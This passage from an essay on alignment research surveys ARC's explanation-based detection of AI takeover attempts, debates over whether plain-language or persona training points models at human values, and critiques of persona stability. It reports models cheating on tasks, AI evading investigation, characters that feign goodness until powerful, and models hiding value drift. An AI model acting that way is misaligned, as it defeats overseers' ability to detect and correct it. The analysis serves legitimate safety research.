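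Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its work as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. This is the clearest test that any of the direct programs has set itself, and that period hasn't ended. Christiano concedes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

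ARC has postponed the pointers problem, but the problem remains. Asked how ARC's methods would detect an attempt to seize power, Christiano said the methods would never output "the model is trying to take over". Instead, people would ask how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and the estimate would jump when the attempt began. But it wouldn't jump if the AI could ensure that an investigation found nothing. To cover that case, he said, ARC would eventually have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of people's observations and not just the observations. The vault's owner likewise needed to ask about the diamond and not the video. ARC itself calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of its agenda.

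One commenter doubted that explanations could fill this gap at all. Whether an action serves someone's purposes depends on what she asked for, what she meant by it and whom the action affects. A complete account of the AI's computation would include every distinction the AI makes but wouldn't identify the ones that matter to her.

### An argument that a safe method would prove too much

In 2022, a response to the vault report suggested that ARC's original goal might be impossible. It describes a hypothetical method that learns from cases people can judge and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't judge.

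A method that meets these modest-sounding demands can be run repeatedly, with the new "yes" cases added to the training data each time. Suppose there are a million possible cases and people can judge 1,000 of them. If every round adds at least one case, then after at most 999,000 rounds the reporters have found every "yes", and all other cases must be "no". So a method that safely generalizes a little would generalize completely, as long as someone can always train a predictor that has learned something useful about the remaining cases.

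The trouble comes with strange cases, such as a robot surgeon turning a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's body would be healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth, because the food's molecules would have the opposite handedness to its own. If the surgeon reversed a diamond in the same way, the owner wouldn't mind. The reporter seems to need to know what people value about dogs and diamonds to decide whether "the dog is healthy" and "the diamond is safe" still apply. Its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where that knowledge would come from.

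The proposers said they had found no formal contradiction, and commenters criticized the setup. One pointed out that the method was defined only for questions with objective answers. If the mirrored dog is a borderline case, it falls outside that set, and if the set does include such cases, it was never plausible to assume that the method works on all of it. Others said that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" and a planner could stick to plans where the diamond is clearly safe. The proposers replied that knowing when to be this cautious also requires knowledge of people's values. For example, the person who labeled the data might never have heard of mirror-image molecules, and would then see nothing unusual about the dog until it starved.

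The objections refute the claim that a safe method is impossible, since a method may stop making progress before it reaches the odd cases. The mirrored dog example still shows that a system can't learn from a few factual labels which odd cases to avoid. But the argument depends on the set of labels being narrow, and a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing about what people want for their dogs. Optimists can point to this writing as a possible source of the knowledge.

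### Plain words as pointers

Matthew Barnett made an influential version of the optimists' case in 2023. He argued that GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people could, and that anyone could get its judgment by asking. He concluded that specifying a function that makes such judgments, which some alignment researchers had presented as a central difficulty, was turning out to be easier than they had suggested. On this view, a designer who wants a controller to keep people comfortable can write "keep people comfortable" instead of finding a variable for comfort, because the model already connects those words to roughly what she means.

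Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting it to care about those values, as with Ngo's alien, who understood human happiness perfectly and was indifferent to it. Barnett answered that his point was about specification. He argued that if people can call on a function that judges outcomes well, they have a target for training, whatever the AI that provides it wants.

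That answers the reply under Wentworth's definition, but only for ordinary outcomes. A function that judges everyday cases well may still fail when a search optimizes hard for it, as the experiments with reward models showed. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's plan also wrote that a more human-like AI is more likely to contain the concepts people care about, but that this doesn't make people more likely to be able to point at them.

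A stronger answer claims that understanding and motivation aren't so separate in a language model. The best-known version is the persona selection model, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published in February 2026. It holds that a model trained to predict text learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and that later training selects one of them, the assistant. Developers can therefore choose a character who already cares about helping, instead of having to attach a foreign goal to a human concept.

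In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, the critic Bostock grants that this explains a good deal. A model trained on old-fashioned bird names starts answering other questions in Victorian prose, apparently because it is playing someone from that period. Training a model to be bad in one way tends to make it bad in others. A modest number of examples of helpfulness makes the assistant helpful in many situations the examples didn't cover.

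A model that understands a request and still does something else would be evidence against the optimists. Researchers have seen this. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks, though a model can also cheat because a task's wording misled it. Christiano writes that current systems are not aligned with human intent, and that recent evidence makes it look more likely that penalties just teach models to avoid being penalized. A commenter on his post added that the recent hacking incidents seemed to occur at similar rates in all the leading models, however much their developers had invested in alignment.

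These cases weaken the claim that understanding is enough, but they don't show that the models lack human concepts or that current methods must fail. Christiano, who runs the rival program, thinks there is only a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks developers could push those methods much harder than they do, but that they may do it badly.

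### Whether the assistant's character would last

Bostock objects that the text models learn from contains no example of a being that is both kind and superhumanly intelligent, so a model trained to that level of intelligence would have to invent how its character behaves.

Bostock pictures a language model as a betting market. Many small predictors bet on the next word, and the ones that bet well on human writing become rich. Training the assistant then moves money among predictors that are already rich, which is why it takes few examples and the assistant seems human. Training on long, difficult problems instead rewards whatever solves them, which at superhuman levels must include ways of thinking that no human writer had.

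In one example, a robot wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby, and would reject the idea if it came up. But a far more intelligent AI will have options that its friendly character has never encountered. Human values would also change as people became wiser, but through a different process, human learning. Bostock compares the two processes to throwing a paintball and later shooting an arrow at the same wall in the dark, where the arrow is unlikely to hit the paint. Bostock notes that the theorems on natural latents can't help here because such an AI would predict the world better than people do.

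The commenters had several answers:

- People who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either, so the comparison is unfair unless Bostock specifies how they would do it.
- A character built up during training should persist as ability grows. On this view the real danger is a character that only pretended to be good, perhaps one modeled on stories of resentful servants, and that stops pretending once it is powerful.
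- Developers don't need a superhuman character. They could train AI safety researchers of human ability, whose kind of character is well represented in the text, and let them work on the rest.
- Short-term rewards don't seem to give today's models strong views about the distant future. One commenter suspected that developers could train a brilliant programmer to pursue any of several long-term visions without making it worse at programming.

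Bostock answered only some of this. For example, an AI researcher that understood the danger might refuse to build its successor, but Bostock expected its developer to retrain it until it stopped refusing.

Another commenter thought that the character could fail even if the model extended it correctly. Because the assistant isn't a real person, the closest thing to a fact about it is its developers' idea of it. Suppose they believe that their benevolent character would almost certainly never cause a million deaths. A superintelligent model might work out that someone could steal it and use it to make biological weapons, and that this is more likely than its developers think. It could then conclude that it is not the character they had in mind. This is an instance of the pointers problem in which the assistant's name is the pointer.

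Researchers could partly test both views by giving one model more and more training on hard problems and checking after each stage whether its judgments on unfamiliar moral questions had drifted from those of its original character. The larger the drift, the more the results would favor Bostock over the reply that character persists. Anthropic's persona vectors already let researchers track some changes of this sort during training. But the disagreement is about abilities that no model in the test would have, and a model that had learned to hide its drift would appear stable.
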